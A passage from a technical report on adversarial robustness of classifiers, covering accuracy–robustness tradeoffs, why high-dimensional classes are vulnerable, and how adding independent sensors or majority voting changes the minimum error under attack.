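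Their theorem shows that the most accurate classifier is never the least sensitive one, provided that a single parameter has the largest influence and that the best boundary moves when this parameter changes. Under these conditions, sensitivity is not at a minimum where accuracy is at its maximum, so some small movement of the boundaries reduces sensitivity while hardly affecting accuracy. The first condition fails in the one-number example with equally spread classes, because both classes have equal influence. There, the threshold at zero is both the most accurate and the least sensitive.

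In a numerical example, one class has mean 0 and standard deviation 9, and the other has mean 9 and standard deviation 4. The most accurate classifier assigns readings between 3.65 and 18.78 to the narrower class and has an accuracy of 78.9%. Widening the interval to 1.83–20.60 lowers accuracy to 77.7% and reduces sensitivity by 40%. When an attacker raises the narrower class's standard deviation from 4 to 7, accuracy is 69.5% with the wider interval and 68.6% with the original. When the attacker changes all four parameters, the figures are 69.4% and 68.1%.

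With an attack budget of 1, the same two classifiers have almost equal attacked errors, at 26.1% for the more accurate classifier and 26.0% for the other. With a budget of 2, the attacked errors are 32.2% and 30.4%. The less accurate classifier is the better choice only against a fairly strong attacker, and its advantage is small.

The theorem from Al Makdah and colleagues shows that accuracy and robustness conflict at one point, but not how steep the tradeoff is. It also compares classifiers for fixed distributions. When the researchers compare different pairs of equally spread normal classes, accuracy and robustness improve together as the classes move apart, so a designer who can reduce the overlap does not face the same choice. The theorem therefore does not fully support their conclusion that the data determine both performance and robustness, however sophisticated the algorithm.

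### When the Bayes classifier is itself fragile

Accuracy and robustness conflict much more when one class has almost no variance in some direction and the other varies in every direction. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, prove that for two such normal classes, almost every reading of the low-variance class lies next to the Bayes boundary. Any small step in the low-variance direction changes the reading to one that class almost never produces, so the Bayes classifier assigns it to the other class. The same holds for mixtures of normal distributions if every component has such a counterpart in the other class.

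Suppose a sensor returns a single number, and readings from both classes have mean 0, with standard deviations of 0.01 for A and 1 for B. The Bayes classifier answers "A" only within about 0.03 of zero. Its ordinary error is 1.3%, but an attacker who can shift readings by up to 0.1 can make it miss every A-object, raising its error to 55%. The classifier that minimizes error under attack answers "A" within 0.13 of zero. Its ordinary error is about four percentage points higher, at 5.2%, but its error under attack is only 9.2%.

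Symmetric classes show the opposite behavior. Richardson and Weiss model a class of images as a curved surface made of many flat patches, each a normal distribution with a little noise perpendicular to the patch. If all patches have matching spreads and the noise is very small, the Bayes boundary runs midway between the surfaces of the two classes. Almost every reading then keeps its predicted class under any change smaller than half the shortest distance between the surfaces. None of these results depends on how many numbers the reading contains, which counts against explanations that treat high dimension as sufficient for vulnerability.

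This was tested on 15 artificial datasets, 12 of faces and three of handwritten digits. Each was made by fitting such a model to each class of real images and drawing new images from the models, so the Bayes classifier could be calculated exactly. Its accuracy was close to 100%. Robustness was measured as the average Euclidean size of the change needed to alter a classifier's answer. For faces, changes below about 1.5 were almost invisible and changes around 3 were easy to see. Fooling the Bayes classifier took a change of 3.3 on the symmetric version of the male–female dataset and 0.9 on the asymmetric version.

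Next they trained ordinary convolutional networks on the symmetric datasets, for which an accurate and robust classifier is known to exist. All 15 networks were accurate but fragile. For smiling against unsmiling faces, an average change of 0.86 fooled the network, compared with 3.14 for the Bayes classifier. Making the networks wider or deeper did not help, and neither did training on up to a million images. Fooling a support vector machine, which looks for a boundary with a wide margin, took a change of 2.23 when it used a kernel that allows curved boundaries, but only 0.58 when it was limited to flat ones. On these data, the networks' fragility comes from the training method. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by contrast, removing the fragile features from the data made networks robust.

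Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set, produced a robust network at only one setting, and that network was markedly less accurate than either the Bayes classifier or the curved support vector machine. A loss of accuracy after adversarial training is therefore not evidence that accuracy and robustness conflict in the data. However, the attacks don't necessarily find the smallest change that fools a classifier, so they may make the support vector machine look more robust than it is. The Bayes classifier also separates the classes almost perfectly, which means they hardly overlap, so these datasets can't show how much accuracy is lost in exchange for robustness when overlap is heavy.

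### The cost at small budgets

*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026), one of two 2026 papers on overlapping classes in general, bounds how far the robust optimum's boundary can lie from the Bayes boundary within a bounded region. The distance is at most of order √ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and at most of order ε if it is smooth. The proof assumes two classes with continuous densities that change at a limited rate near the boundary. The gap between the weighted densities must also grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary, which rules out broad regions where the classes are equally likely. The proof also assumes that the classifier can take any shape. This matters because Nakkiran had earlier constructed a problem in which no linear classifier has both low ordinary error and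 low error under attack.

The bound on distance also implies a bound on error. Close to the Bayes boundary the two classes are almost equally likely, so mislabelling a reading there adds little to the error rate. Moving a smooth boundary by a distance of order ε therefore adds ordinary error of order ε², while the attack usually adds error of order ε. The tight and scattered classes in the table follow this pattern. At a budget of 0.1, robustness lowers ordinary accuracy by 0.12 points and the attack adds 2.3 points of error. At a budget of 0.5, five times larger, the reduction in ordinary accuracy is 2.7 points, more than twenty times larger, and the attack adds 10.3 points of error.

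These bounds assume the distributions are known. To get the same bounds from a sample, Morris and colleagues need a number of examples that grows at least as fast as (1/ε) to the power 1.5d, where d is the number of values in a reading. For ten values and ε = 0.1, that is 10¹⁵ examples, ignoring constants. So the bound for known distributions can be small while a classifier trained on any feasible dataset still does much worse.

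Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, allow rougher problems and find a higher price. They start by splitting a classifier's attacked error. Its excess over the Bayes error lies between half the following sum and the whole of it:

(excess ordinary error) + (boundary susceptibility),

where boundary susceptibility is the probability that an object's reading has points with both labels within the attacker's reach. This holds for every classifier and every pair of distributions. In the one-number example with a budget of 1, the threshold at zero has no excess ordinary error and a susceptibility of 15.7%. Its attacked error exceeds the Bayes error by 13.6 points.

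A classifier can reduce its susceptibility by using a shorter decision boundary, and the paper's lower bound relies on the tradeoff this creates. For example, A might be slightly more likely in a narrow strip of readings, with B more likely on either side. If the classifier labels the strip "A", readings near the strip's edges become susceptible. If it labels the strip "B", it makes more ordinary errors inside it. These losses add up over many strips, and even perfect knowledge of the distribution wouldn't prevent them.

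The size of this unavoidable part depends on how smoothly the probability of class A varies across readings and on how many readings are almost equally likely to belong to either class. Zhang and colleagues also assume that readings fill a unit cube without empty or very dense regions. If the probability varies at a limited rate and a moderate number of readings are ambiguous (smoothness 1 and margin exponent ½ in their notation), the unavoidable excess in the worst case is of order ε^(3/4). A budget of 0.01 then gives an excess of about 0.03, again ignoring constants, instead of the 0.01 expected for a smooth boundary.

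They also calculate how much a designer can reduce attacked error by accepting more ordinary error. In the same setting, a classifier allowed no more than about 0.001 of excess ordinary error has an excess attacked error of around 0.1. Raising the allowance to about 0.03 reduces the excess attacked error to around 0.03, and raising it further doesn't help. These orders of magnitude apply to the least favourable distributions that meet the assumptions and exclude the error from limited data.

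With limited data, the conflict can be milder than the asymptotic theory suggests. The paper proves that in some circumstances no method can learn at the best possible rate for both ordinary and adversarial error. In its example, the penalty for insisting on the best ordinary rate is a factor of order n^(1/24), where n is the number of training examples. For a million examples, n^(1/24) is about 1.8.

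### Large or small?

If a sensor returns a few numbers and an attacker can move each by a tenth of the noise, making the classifier robust should lower overall ordinary accuracy by well under one percentage point in most problems with a smooth boundary. The exceptions are problems where one class is much thinner than the other in some direction, or where the boundary has many fine strips. A rare class also needs a separate check.

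With cameras and other sensors that record thousands of values per reading, a budget that looks tiny for each value can still erase a large share of the evidence, as in the example of the 100 weak numbers. A loss of six points of ordinary accuracy would then be plausible. Published comparisons seldom isolate the accuracy lost to robustness. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* contrasts 71% attacked accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with over 99% for a different model that faced no attack. The budget was 8 steps out of 255 per colour value. Most of that 28-point gap may be damage from the attack or a difference between the models. Measuring the loss from robustness would require comparing the ordinary accuracy of the best standard classifier and the best robust one on the same data. With trained networks, even that comparison includes any accuracy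 that adversarial training loses unnecessarily.

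## Vulnerability when the classes do not overlap

A modern camera records thousands of values per reading, and a photograph of a pedestrian is hardly ever identical to one of a cyclist. Such classes barely overlap, yet trained networks still fail under attack. One explanation is that an attacker can still change readings enough to make the classes overlap, as with the sensor that returns 0 and 0.2. Another is that a robust classifier exists but training has not found it.

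### Nearness in many dimensions

Suppose that readings lie on the surface of a sphere of radius 1, with class A spread evenly over the northern hemisphere and class B over the southern. The equator separates the classes perfectly. When each reading has three values, as on an ordinary globe, 10% of each class lies within 0.1 of the equator, measured along the surface. The share rises to 23% with 10 values and 99.8% with 1,000. With 1,000 values, an attacker who can move a reading by 0.1 can therefore push nearly every reading across the boundary, even though two readings picked at random are typically about 1.57 apart. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure.

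Redrawing the boundary does not help, as *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* proves. Suppose the classifier answers "c" on at most half of the sphere. The attacker wants to reach the rest, where the classifier gives some other answer. Among all regions that cover at least half of a sphere, a hemisphere grows least when everything within ε of it is added. The points that the attacker cannot move out of c's region therefore cover no more of the sphere than the points beyond an expanded hemisphere, which is at most √(π/8) exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) for readings with n values. The last step turns area into probability. If class c is nowhere more than V times as dense as an even spread, the safe area holds at most V times its share of the sphere in probability, so

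share of class c that fails under attack ≥ 1 − V √(π/8) exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

In the hemisphere example, V is 2, and with 1,000 values and a budget of 0.1 the bound is 99.2%. Any two-class classifier assigns no more than half of the sphere to at least one class. If the classes are equally common, the minimum error under attack is therefore at least 49.6%, almost as bad as guessing, even though the Bayes error is zero.

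Image values usually run from 0 to 1, so images lie in a cube. For Euclidean changes of size up to ε, the corresponding lower bound on the share of a class that an attacker can defeat is 1 − U exp(−πε²)/(2πε), where U is the highest density of the class. A class spread evenly over half of the cube has U = 2, so an attacker can defeat at least 98.6% of it with changes of size 1 or less. By comparison, two random points are about 23 apart in a cube of 3,072 dimensions, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph. An attacker who may replace any 120 of those values can defeat at least 96% of the same class. The theorem is much weaker in the maximum norm, and it gives no information for the common limit of 8/255.

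The region that the attacker wants to reach can also be tiny. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) use an inequality for small regions, which implies that all but about 4% of the cube lies within a distance of 3.1 from any region that fills a millionth of its volume. A classifier that is wrong on only a millionth of the cube therefore has an error close to nearly every point.

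An obvious objection is that photographs do not fill a cube evenly. In 2018, Alhussein Fawzi, Hamza Fawzi and Omar Fawzi instead assumed that a smooth generator makes the images from normally distributed random numbers. Under that assumption, every classifier has adversarial examples, according to a summary by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. The crowding then occurs among the lists of random numbers, and the images themselves may lie on a thin surface. At least 97.7% of these lists are within a distance of 2 of any region that holds half of the probability, while a list of 400 numbers is typically about 20 from the origin. The generator turns a short step between lists into a limited change in the image, and the size of that change depends on how much the generator stretches the step. Real scenes need not come from such a generator.

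Ordinary testing can easily miss a nearby decision boundary because few directions lead to it. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* reports tests of networks that each distinguished two kinds of German traffic sign. A typical network labelled 98.5% of test images correctly, but 77% of the images were vulnerable to a small attack. The researchers tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable image. Random changes up to twice the size of the successful attack caused errors on 0.4% of these images, and changes up to ten times its size caused errors on 36%. A sensor system that passes a noise test may therefore still be easy to attack.

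### Classes that escape the theorems

The bounds depend heavily on how concentrated each class is. Suppose a class is spread evenly over a cube covering nine tenths of each value's range. In 3,072 dimensions, its density U is about 10¹⁴⁰, and the bound gives no information until the Euclidean budget exceeds about 10. Real image classes are far more concentrated, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

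*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* attributes adversarial vulnerability more to the data distribution than to the number of dimensions. It enlarges the images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels, by replacing every pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels, which multiplies the number of dimensions by b². The paper proves that the Euclidean change needed to defeat every classifier then grows by a factor of b. The Euclidean length of the image grows by the same factor, so the enlarged digits are no easier to attack relative to their length. Networks with ordinary training nevertheless became much more fragile on the enlarged digits, which the paper attributes to weak training. With adversarial training, the tolerated change doubled when the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts.

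A second comparison held the number of dimensions almost fixed. CIFAR-10 photographs have 3,072 values and the digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136, yet networks were far more vulnerable on the photographs, with or without adversarial training. The paper attributes this to photographs varying in more ways, which makes their classes less concentrated. This is plausible, but the experiment compared trained networks, so it could not measure the limit for all classifiers.

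*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) derives a condition that data must meet for a robust classifier to exist. If some classifier has an attacked error of at most δ with a Euclidean budget of ε, at least one class must have a share 1 − δ of its readings inside a region of volume at most C exp(−nε), where C is the volume the classifier assigns to that class. This is because safe readings lie more than ε inside their class's region, and in many dimensions the interior of a region is very small. For example, a ball in 100 dimensions loses 99.997% of its volume when its radius shrinks by a tenth. This report calls classes confined in this way "localised" rather than "concentrated", the paper's term, to avoid confusion with concentration of measure.

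The second theorem adds a separation condition to localisation, since two localised classes may occupy the same small region. If each class has a region holding at least 1 − δ of its readings, and at most a share γ of its readings lie within 2ε of the other classes' regions, then some classifier has an error under attack of at most δ + γ. The transport theorem uses the same 2ε margin, so the condition amounts to requiring that the classes overlap little after perturbation. Measurements of separation in image datasets help assess whether photographs meet this condition.

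Pal and colleagues give an example on the same sphere. All readings of one class lie within 0.1 of a pole, with no upper limit on their density, and the other class is spread evenly over the rest. With 1,000 values per reading, nearly all of the second class lies about 1.57 from the pole. A classifier with its boundary 0.8 from the pole therefore stays almost perfectly accurate under attacks with a budget of 0.6. The hemispheres have the same number of dimensions and also do not overlap, yet a budget of 0.1 defeats every classifier there. Robustness therefore depends on the shape of the classes as well as the number of dimensions. The theorem proves only that a robust classifier exists and gives no general method of finding it.

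### Higher resolution, smaller attacks

In June 2026 Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues published a study comparing classifiers trained on the same pictures at different resolutions. They used photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, photographs of food in 30 classes, and AI-generated pictures classified by which of 10 image generators made them. They shrank each picture to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. For every collection and size, they trained four kinds of network under each of four conditions: no defence, JPEG compression, a denoising step, and adversarial training. They trained 192 networks in total.

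To test for localisation, the researchers drew a box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images vary most. For the seeds, the average side of the box fell from 0.45 of a value's range at 32 pixels to 0.05 at 96 pixels, and the other collections showed the same trend. Boxes this small make the bound for the cube useless for the attack sizes in the study. However, the measurement is rough. It needed at least 30,000 images per class, so the researchers produced most of them by flipping, cropping and filtering a few hundred originals, and a box around such samples can miss the rarer members of a class.

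According to the theory, stronger localisation allows for robust classifiers, but the trained networks still became easier to fool. For the most robust network at each size, the table gives the distortion needed to make it misclassify 90% of the images it had labelled correctly. The Euclidean lengths are calculated from the per-value distortion and the number of values.

| Collection | Mean squared change per value, 64 pixels | Same, 400 pixels | Euclidean length, 64 pixels | Same, 400 pixels |
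|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.00067 | 0.000043 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 0.00032 | 0.000057 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated pictures | 0.000071 | 0.0000031 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The distortion needed per value fell by a factor of 6 to 23 on the larger images. The total Euclidean length of the change rose, so an attacker limited to a fixed Euclidean distance would do worse on them, but it rose by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.6. Under the theorem on enlarged digits, it would have risen by a factor of 6.25 if the extra pixels had just repeated the old ones. The per-value figure is the better guide to physical attacks, because a sticker changes the pixels it covers by about the same amount at any resolution.

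The attacker needed only a moderately larger change to force a particular wrong answer than to force any wrong answer. On the food images, the mean squared change had to be 3.6 times larger at 64 pixels and 2.6 times larger at 400.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, data or networks cause the trend, but a simple argument suggests that the networks do. A designer could shrink a 400-pixel image by averaging neighbouring pixels, then pass the result to the robust 64-pixel network. Averaging cannot increase the mean squared change, so an attacker would need roughly as much distortion per value as when attacking the 64-pixel network directly. The argument is approximate because the study shrank its images by interpolation, and the small images usually gave lower ordinary accuracy. Still, extra pixels give a classifier more information and need not make it more fragile.

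### Fragile features that predict the class

If a robust classifier exists, something must lead training away from it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* attributes this to predictive but fragile features, and tests the idea by training a network on those features alone. The researchers slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training image until a standard network assigned it a new, randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. An image that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "ship". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels.

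The new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. Because the new labels were random, the small alterations were almost the only link between picture and label, so they must have contained patterns that also identify real ships. Gabriel Goh later found that traces of ordinary, robust features had leaked into the altered images and could account for a small part of the accuracy.

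A stricter version of the experiment rules out that leak. The researchers gave every image in a class the same wrong label, such as "ship" for every dog. The visible features now consistently indicated the wrong class, so a network that relied on them would have done badly in the test, but the network still reached 43.7% accuracy. On a simplified version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy was 87.9% in the first version of the experiment and 64.4% in the stricter one.

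This is strong evidence that networks use fragile features, but those features are not the only possible cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* notes that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing useful. In the paper's example without overlap, one boundary separates the two classes with perfect accuracy and robustness, while standard training produces a different boundary that is accurate but fragile. The lowest possible error under attack is zero, so all of the vulnerability comes from training.

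### Features that share neurons

A network may also be vulnerable because of how it stores features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) starts from the idea that networks represent more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition. Networks can do this when only a few features are active at a time. However, the directions that represent different features cannot all be at right angles, so each active feature produces a weak false signal in others.

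Suppose that 100 features share 20 neurons as evenly as possible. Each feature then leaks about a fifth of its strength into every other. An attacker who changes the other 99 features by 0.1 each, in directions chosen so that their effects add up, moves the remaining one by about 2, although the whole change has a Euclidean length of only 1. The effects of random changes of the same size would mostly cancel.

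Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks, again with 100 features and 20 neurons, trained to reconstruct their input. They trained 30 of them on data in which features were active between 10% and 100% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition, and vulnerability rose with it, apart from a dip where features settled into opposite pairs. The influence also ran the other way, since adversarial training reduced superposition. In the networks compared in detail, it roughly halved the interference between features.

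The evidence from ResNet18, a full-sized image network, is less direct because nobody knows how to set its superposition by hand. The researchers trained a second network to break ResNet18's internal signals down into separate features. This worked better on adversarially trained versions, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Attacked images also activated more of these features, 351 on average in the last stage compared with 126 for clean images. Both findings fit the explanation, but neither shows that reducing superposition would make ResNet18 robust. The argument does not depend on class overlap, since the small networks had no classes.

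### Class regions larger than the concept

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compare all the images that a network classifies as cats with actual pictures of cats. They start from random noise, adjust it until the network is more than 90% confident of a class, and repeat this many times. Then they estimate the number of directions in which the resulting images vary appreciably. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while natural photographs of one class varied in about 10. Most of the images that the network classifies as cats look like noise to a person.

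A class region that extends in nearly every direction is likely to pass close to any given image. In a simplified model with ellipsoidal regions, the squared distance from a random point to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region gains dimensions. Among 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack had class regions with fewer dimensions, though even the most robust network's regions had about 250.

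The way Salvatore and colleagues sample the regions weakens this evidence. If a network is fragile, noise needs only a slight adjustment to reach any class, so the samples remain almost pure noise and vary in every direction. The measured dimension is then partly another measure of fragility, so the two should correlate. The comparison with people is also uneven, because it compares everything the network accepts with natural photographs only, and people would recognise many other pictures of cats.

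The explanation could hold even if the classes did not overlap, because the regions extend far beyond the readings a sensor would normally produce. It describes where the trained network went wrong, but not why training produced such regions.

### Too few examples to learn the robust rule

Classifiers can be vulnerable even when the classes do not overlap, and one reason can be a shortage of data. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) prove that there may be too little data to learn a robust classifier even when one exists and an accurate classifier is easy to learn. In their construction, a reading has d values. Each of the first d − 1 is +1 or −1 at random, and a fixed but arbitrary table assigns a class to every combination of them. The last value is tiny, and its sign matches the class.

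A classifier that uses only the sign of the last value is always right on unaltered readings, but an attacker can set that value to zero with a very small change. A robust classifier would ignore the last value and look up the other values in the table. No change with a Euclidean length below 1 can make this lookup fail. However, the learner does not know the table, and because the entries are arbitrary, it cannot infer those for unseen combinations from the examples it has seen.

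With a million training examples, the construction uses 27 values per reading. The first 26 values can form about 67 million combinations, and the training set covers at most 1.5% of them. For the other combinations, a learner can only guess the class once the attack has erased the last value. Every learning method therefore has an attacked error of at least 49%, averaged over all possible tables. The classes do not overlap, and the minimum attacked error is zero for any Euclidean budget below 1.

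An arbitrary table is the worst case, and real classes have patterns that a learner can exploit. Prach and Lampert also give an upper limit on the number of examples needed. Suppose each example has d values between 0 and 1, and some classifier withstands changes of up to δ in every value. Then 37 × ⌈1/δ⌉ᵈ examples are enough to learn a classifier that withstands changes of up to δ/2 with 99% accuracy on average. With 10 values and δ = 0.1, that is 370 billion examples.

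The effect is milder on real images. Robust accuracy rose reliably with the amount of training data on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of CIFAR-10. Networks built for robustness could label their training images correctly under attack and failed mainly on new images. Classifiers could still reach good ordinary accuracy using directions in which the images barely vary, just as they can using the tiny last value in the construction. Ordinary training will use such directions no matter how many examples it has, so extra data helps most when training also penalises fragility.

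## What theory says about adding an independent sensor

A second sensor can lower the minimum error under attack, which training cannot do. How much it helps depends on whether the two sensors err independently and how many sensors the attacker can reach.

### Why overlap shrinks

Two sensors are conditionally independent if, once the class is known, the reading of one gives no further information about the reading of the other. The probability density of a pair of readings is then the product of the separate densities. A convenient measure of how alike two distributions are is the Bhattacharyya coefficient,

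BC(P, Q) = ∫ √(p(x) q(x)) dx,

where p and q are the densities of the two classes. It is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they share no readings. For conditionally independent sensors the integral splits into two factors:

BC(both sensors) = BC(sensor 1) × BC(sensor 2).

Overlap is the integral of the smaller of p and q, and the smaller of two numbers is never more than the square root of their product. The overlap is therefore at most BC, and with equally common classes the Bayes error is at most half of BC. In the one-number example, with class means of ±2 and a standard deviation of 1, BC is 0.135, so the Bayes error is at most 6.8%. Its actual value is 2.3%. Adding a second, independent sensor with the same class distributions reduces BC to 0.018, the upper bound to 0.9%, and the actual Bayes error to 0.23%.

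The product rule guarantees that the cap on the error falls, but not that the error itself does. Suppose each sensor outputs "A" or "B" and is right 90% of the time. Two such sensors are both wrong 1% of the time and disagree 18% of the time. When they disagree, the classifier can do no better than guess at random, so the error is 1% plus half of 18%, or 10%, the same as with one sensor. A third sensor breaks the ties and lowers the error to 2.8%.

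### Two sensors in the one-number example

For normally distributed classes, the Gaussian theorem gives exact figures. With no attack, it reduces to the textbook formula that *Robust Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2021) uses as its baseline. The table shows the lowest error any classifier can reach in the one-number example, with and without a second identical sensor. The budget of 1 applies to each attacked sensor separately.

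| Sensors | No attack | ε = 1 on every sensor | ε = 1 on one known sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.3% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Two, independent noise | 0.23% | 7.9% | 1.3% |
| Two, noise correlation 0.5 | 1.0% | 12.4% | 2.3% |
| Two, noise correlation −0.5 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 0.11% |

When the noise is independent, each sensor adds its own term to α², the squared distance from a class mean to the midpoint in units of noise. For two sensors, α² is 4 + 4 = 8 without an attack, 1 + 4 = 5 if one is attacked, and 1 + 1 = 2 under a joint attack on both. Adding the second sensor reduces the error by a factor of ten without an attack, but only by a factor of two under a joint attack, so tests without an attacker will overstate how much it improves security. Four such sensors under a joint attack have an error of 2.3%, the same as one sensor without an attack.

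If the attacker can reach only one sensor and the designer knows which, the best classifier gives that sensor half the weight of the other. Equal weights would raise the error under attack from 1.3% to 1.7%, and ignoring the exposed sensor would raise it to 2.3%. When the two sensors' noise has a correlation of 0.5, the best classifier ignores the exposed sensor.

Positive correlation arises when something outside the sensors, such as fog or the distance to the object, disturbs both in the same direction. It limits how much adding sensors can help. For n identical sensors with correlation ρ between every pair, α² without an attack is 4n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which approaches 4/ρ as n grows. At ρ = 0.5 the limit is 8, so an unlimited number of these sensors is no better than two independent ones. Negative correlation is better than independence, because the errors partly cancel when the classifier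 adds the readings, but it is less realistic to hope for.

A new sensor's accuracy in ordinary use does not determine its value under attack. If its noise is independent and its class means lie within the attacker's budget ε of zero, it adds nothing under attack. For example, a very precise sensor with class means of ±0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 misclassifies fewer than one object in a million when used alone without an attack, but it is useless against an attacker with a budget of 1. A noisier sensor with means of ±4 and a standard deviation of 2 misclassifies 2.3% of objects without an attack, the same as the original sensor. Pairing it with the original gives an error of 3.6% under a joint attack, compared with 7.9% for two copies of the original. For security, a large difference between the class means matters more than low noise, provided that the attacker's budget is the same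 for both sensors.

A similar limit holds for distributions of any shape. If the attacker has a separate budget for each of two conditionally independent sensors, they can pair readings from the two classes and make them indistinguishable on each sensor separately. The joint overlap after perturbation is then at least the product of the overlaps on the two sensors. In the example, each sensor's overlap is 31.7%, so the joint overlap is at least 10% and the error is at least 5%. If the attacker can make the classes identical on each sensor separately, both overlaps are 100% and the second sensor provides no defence.

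### When the attacker can replace a whole reading

An attacker with a budget of 1 can change a reading only slightly. One who takes over a sensor, or blinds it and feeds in a false signal, can substitute any value. Suppose the attacker can do this to one sensor of their choice for each object.

With two sensors, the designer can then do no better than guess. Suppose an A-object produces the readings (a₁, a₂) and a B-object produces (b₁, b₂). The attacker changes the A-object's second reading to b₂ and the B-object's first reading to a₁, so both objects now read (a₁, b₂). This works for any two objects, so the minimum error under attack is 50%, however good the sensors are. Mo, Hespanha and Sinopoli (2014), in *Resilient Detection in the Presence of Integrity Attacks*, prove more generally that when the attacker can manipulate at least half of the measurements, the detector with the best worst-case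 performance ignores all of them and relies on how common each class is.

The attacker does not need to switch between sensors. Suppose a coin toss permanently decides which sensor is corrupt, and the designer does not see the result. The attacker makes the corrupt sensor behave as it would for the other class. An A-object with a corrupt first sensor then looks exactly like a B-object with a corrupt second sensor. Watching for longer does not help, because both cases produce sequences of readings with the same distribution.

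A third sensor breaks this symmetry. Let each sensor vote "A" for a positive reading and "B" for a negative one, and let the majority decide. Noise alone makes each vote wrong 2.275% of the time. If all three votes would have been right, the attacker can spoil one and the other two still win. If noise has already spoiled a vote, the attacker spoils a second and the majority is wrong. The attacked error is therefore

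1 − 0.97725³ = 6.7%.

No rule can have an error below 2.3% under attack. The attacker can merge the first two sensors' readings as before, which leaves the designer with only the third sensor, whose Bayes error is 2.3%.

In fact, 6.7% is the lowest error rate under attack that any rule can achieve. A reading is safe under a rule if the rule labels it correctly whatever the attacker does. If a safe A-reading and a safe B-reading had the same value on any sensor, they would differ on at most two sensors, and the attacker could make them identical by changing one sensor value in each. So on every sensor, safe A-readings and safe B-readings can have no values in common, and an object can be safe only if all three of its values fall on its own class's side. The best dividing line on each sensor is at zero, which makes 0.97725³, or about 93.3%, of each class safe, and majority voting achieves this.

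The designer may thus lose the benefit of two sensors for each one the attacker can replace. With m sensors, k of them replaceable, the error is at least the Bayes error of m − 2k untouched sensors. Much of this loss comes from not knowing which sensor to distrust. If the designer knew, the minimum error would be 2.3% instead of 50% with two sensors, and 0.23% instead of 6.7% with three. Without that knowledge, majority voting with five sensors has an error of 0.5% under attack.

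Voting is less accurate than adding up the readings when there is no attack. With three sensors, the majority is wrong on 0.15% of untouched objects, compared with 0.03% for the Bayes classifier. *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Byzantine Sensors* (2017) studies this trade-off between security and efficiency for sensors that report repeatedly, with the same sensors compromised throughout. In a similar setting, *Game Theoretical Approach to Sequential Hypothesis Test with Byzantine Sensors* (2019) analyzes voting against an attacker who makes the compromised sensors behave as if the opposite were true. It proves that the two strategies form an equilibrium, so neither side gains by changing only its own strategy.

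The Bayes classifier fails completely against replacement, because it adds up the readings and one extreme value can outweigh all the others. Delgosha and colleagues make this point about every linear rule and propose a simple fix. Their classifier multiplies each reading by its weight, discards the k largest and k smallest products, and adds up the rest. With three equal sensors and k = 1, only the middle value is left, and its sign is the majority vote. Their full method also drops readings that would do more harm than good under attack. They prove that its error approaches the lowest possible as the number of readings grows, if the noise in each reading is independent.

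Many weak sensors tolerate far fewer replacements than a few strong ones. If each sensor is wrong 2.3% of the time, a large majority vote stays correct until the attacker replaces nearly 48% of them. If 10,000 weak values together give an error of 15.9% without an attack, each votes correctly only 50.4% of the time. The right answer then leads by about 80 votes on average, and an attacker can erase that lead by turning 40 votes. Delgosha and colleagues find a similar threshold in some of their examples. If the attacker changes fewer values than a certain power of the total number, the attack has almost no effect, and above that threshold no classifier does better than a naive one. For equally weak values, the threshold is roughly the square root of their number.

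### When the object itself is ambiguous

All these calculations assume that enough measurement eventually reveals the class. This assumption fails for ambiguous objects such as the pickup, because two identical pickups with different labels produce the same distribution of readings on every sensor. No set of sensors can classify such objects more accurately than the best guess based on complete knowledge of the object.

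Suppose that 4% of objects are pickups, labelled "car" or "truck" with equal probability, and that their readings centre on zero, midway between the clear cases at ±2. The lowest possible error on untouched readings is 4.2% with one sensor, 2.2% with two and 2.0% with four. More sensors cannot reduce it below 2%, an ambiguity floor equal to half the share of objects that are labelled at random.

The overlap stays at 4% or more however many sensors are added. The product rule doesn't predict this floor because it assumes conditionally independent sensors, and these no longer are. When one sensor reads close to zero, the object is more likely to be a pickup, so the other sensor is also more likely to read close to zero. A designer who measured each sensor's Bhattacharyya coefficient separately and multiplied the results would wrongly expect the overlap to vanish as the number of sensors grew.

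An attacker can cause more errors on ambiguous objects if the classifier's boundary runs through the middle of them. With many sensors and a budget of 0.5 on each, the attacker can push nearly every pickup to the wrong side of the boundary, so pickups alone contribute almost 4% error. Moving the boundary so that all pickups get the same label keeps their contribution near 2%, because the attacker can no longer push them across it.

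### Whether redundancy helps or harms

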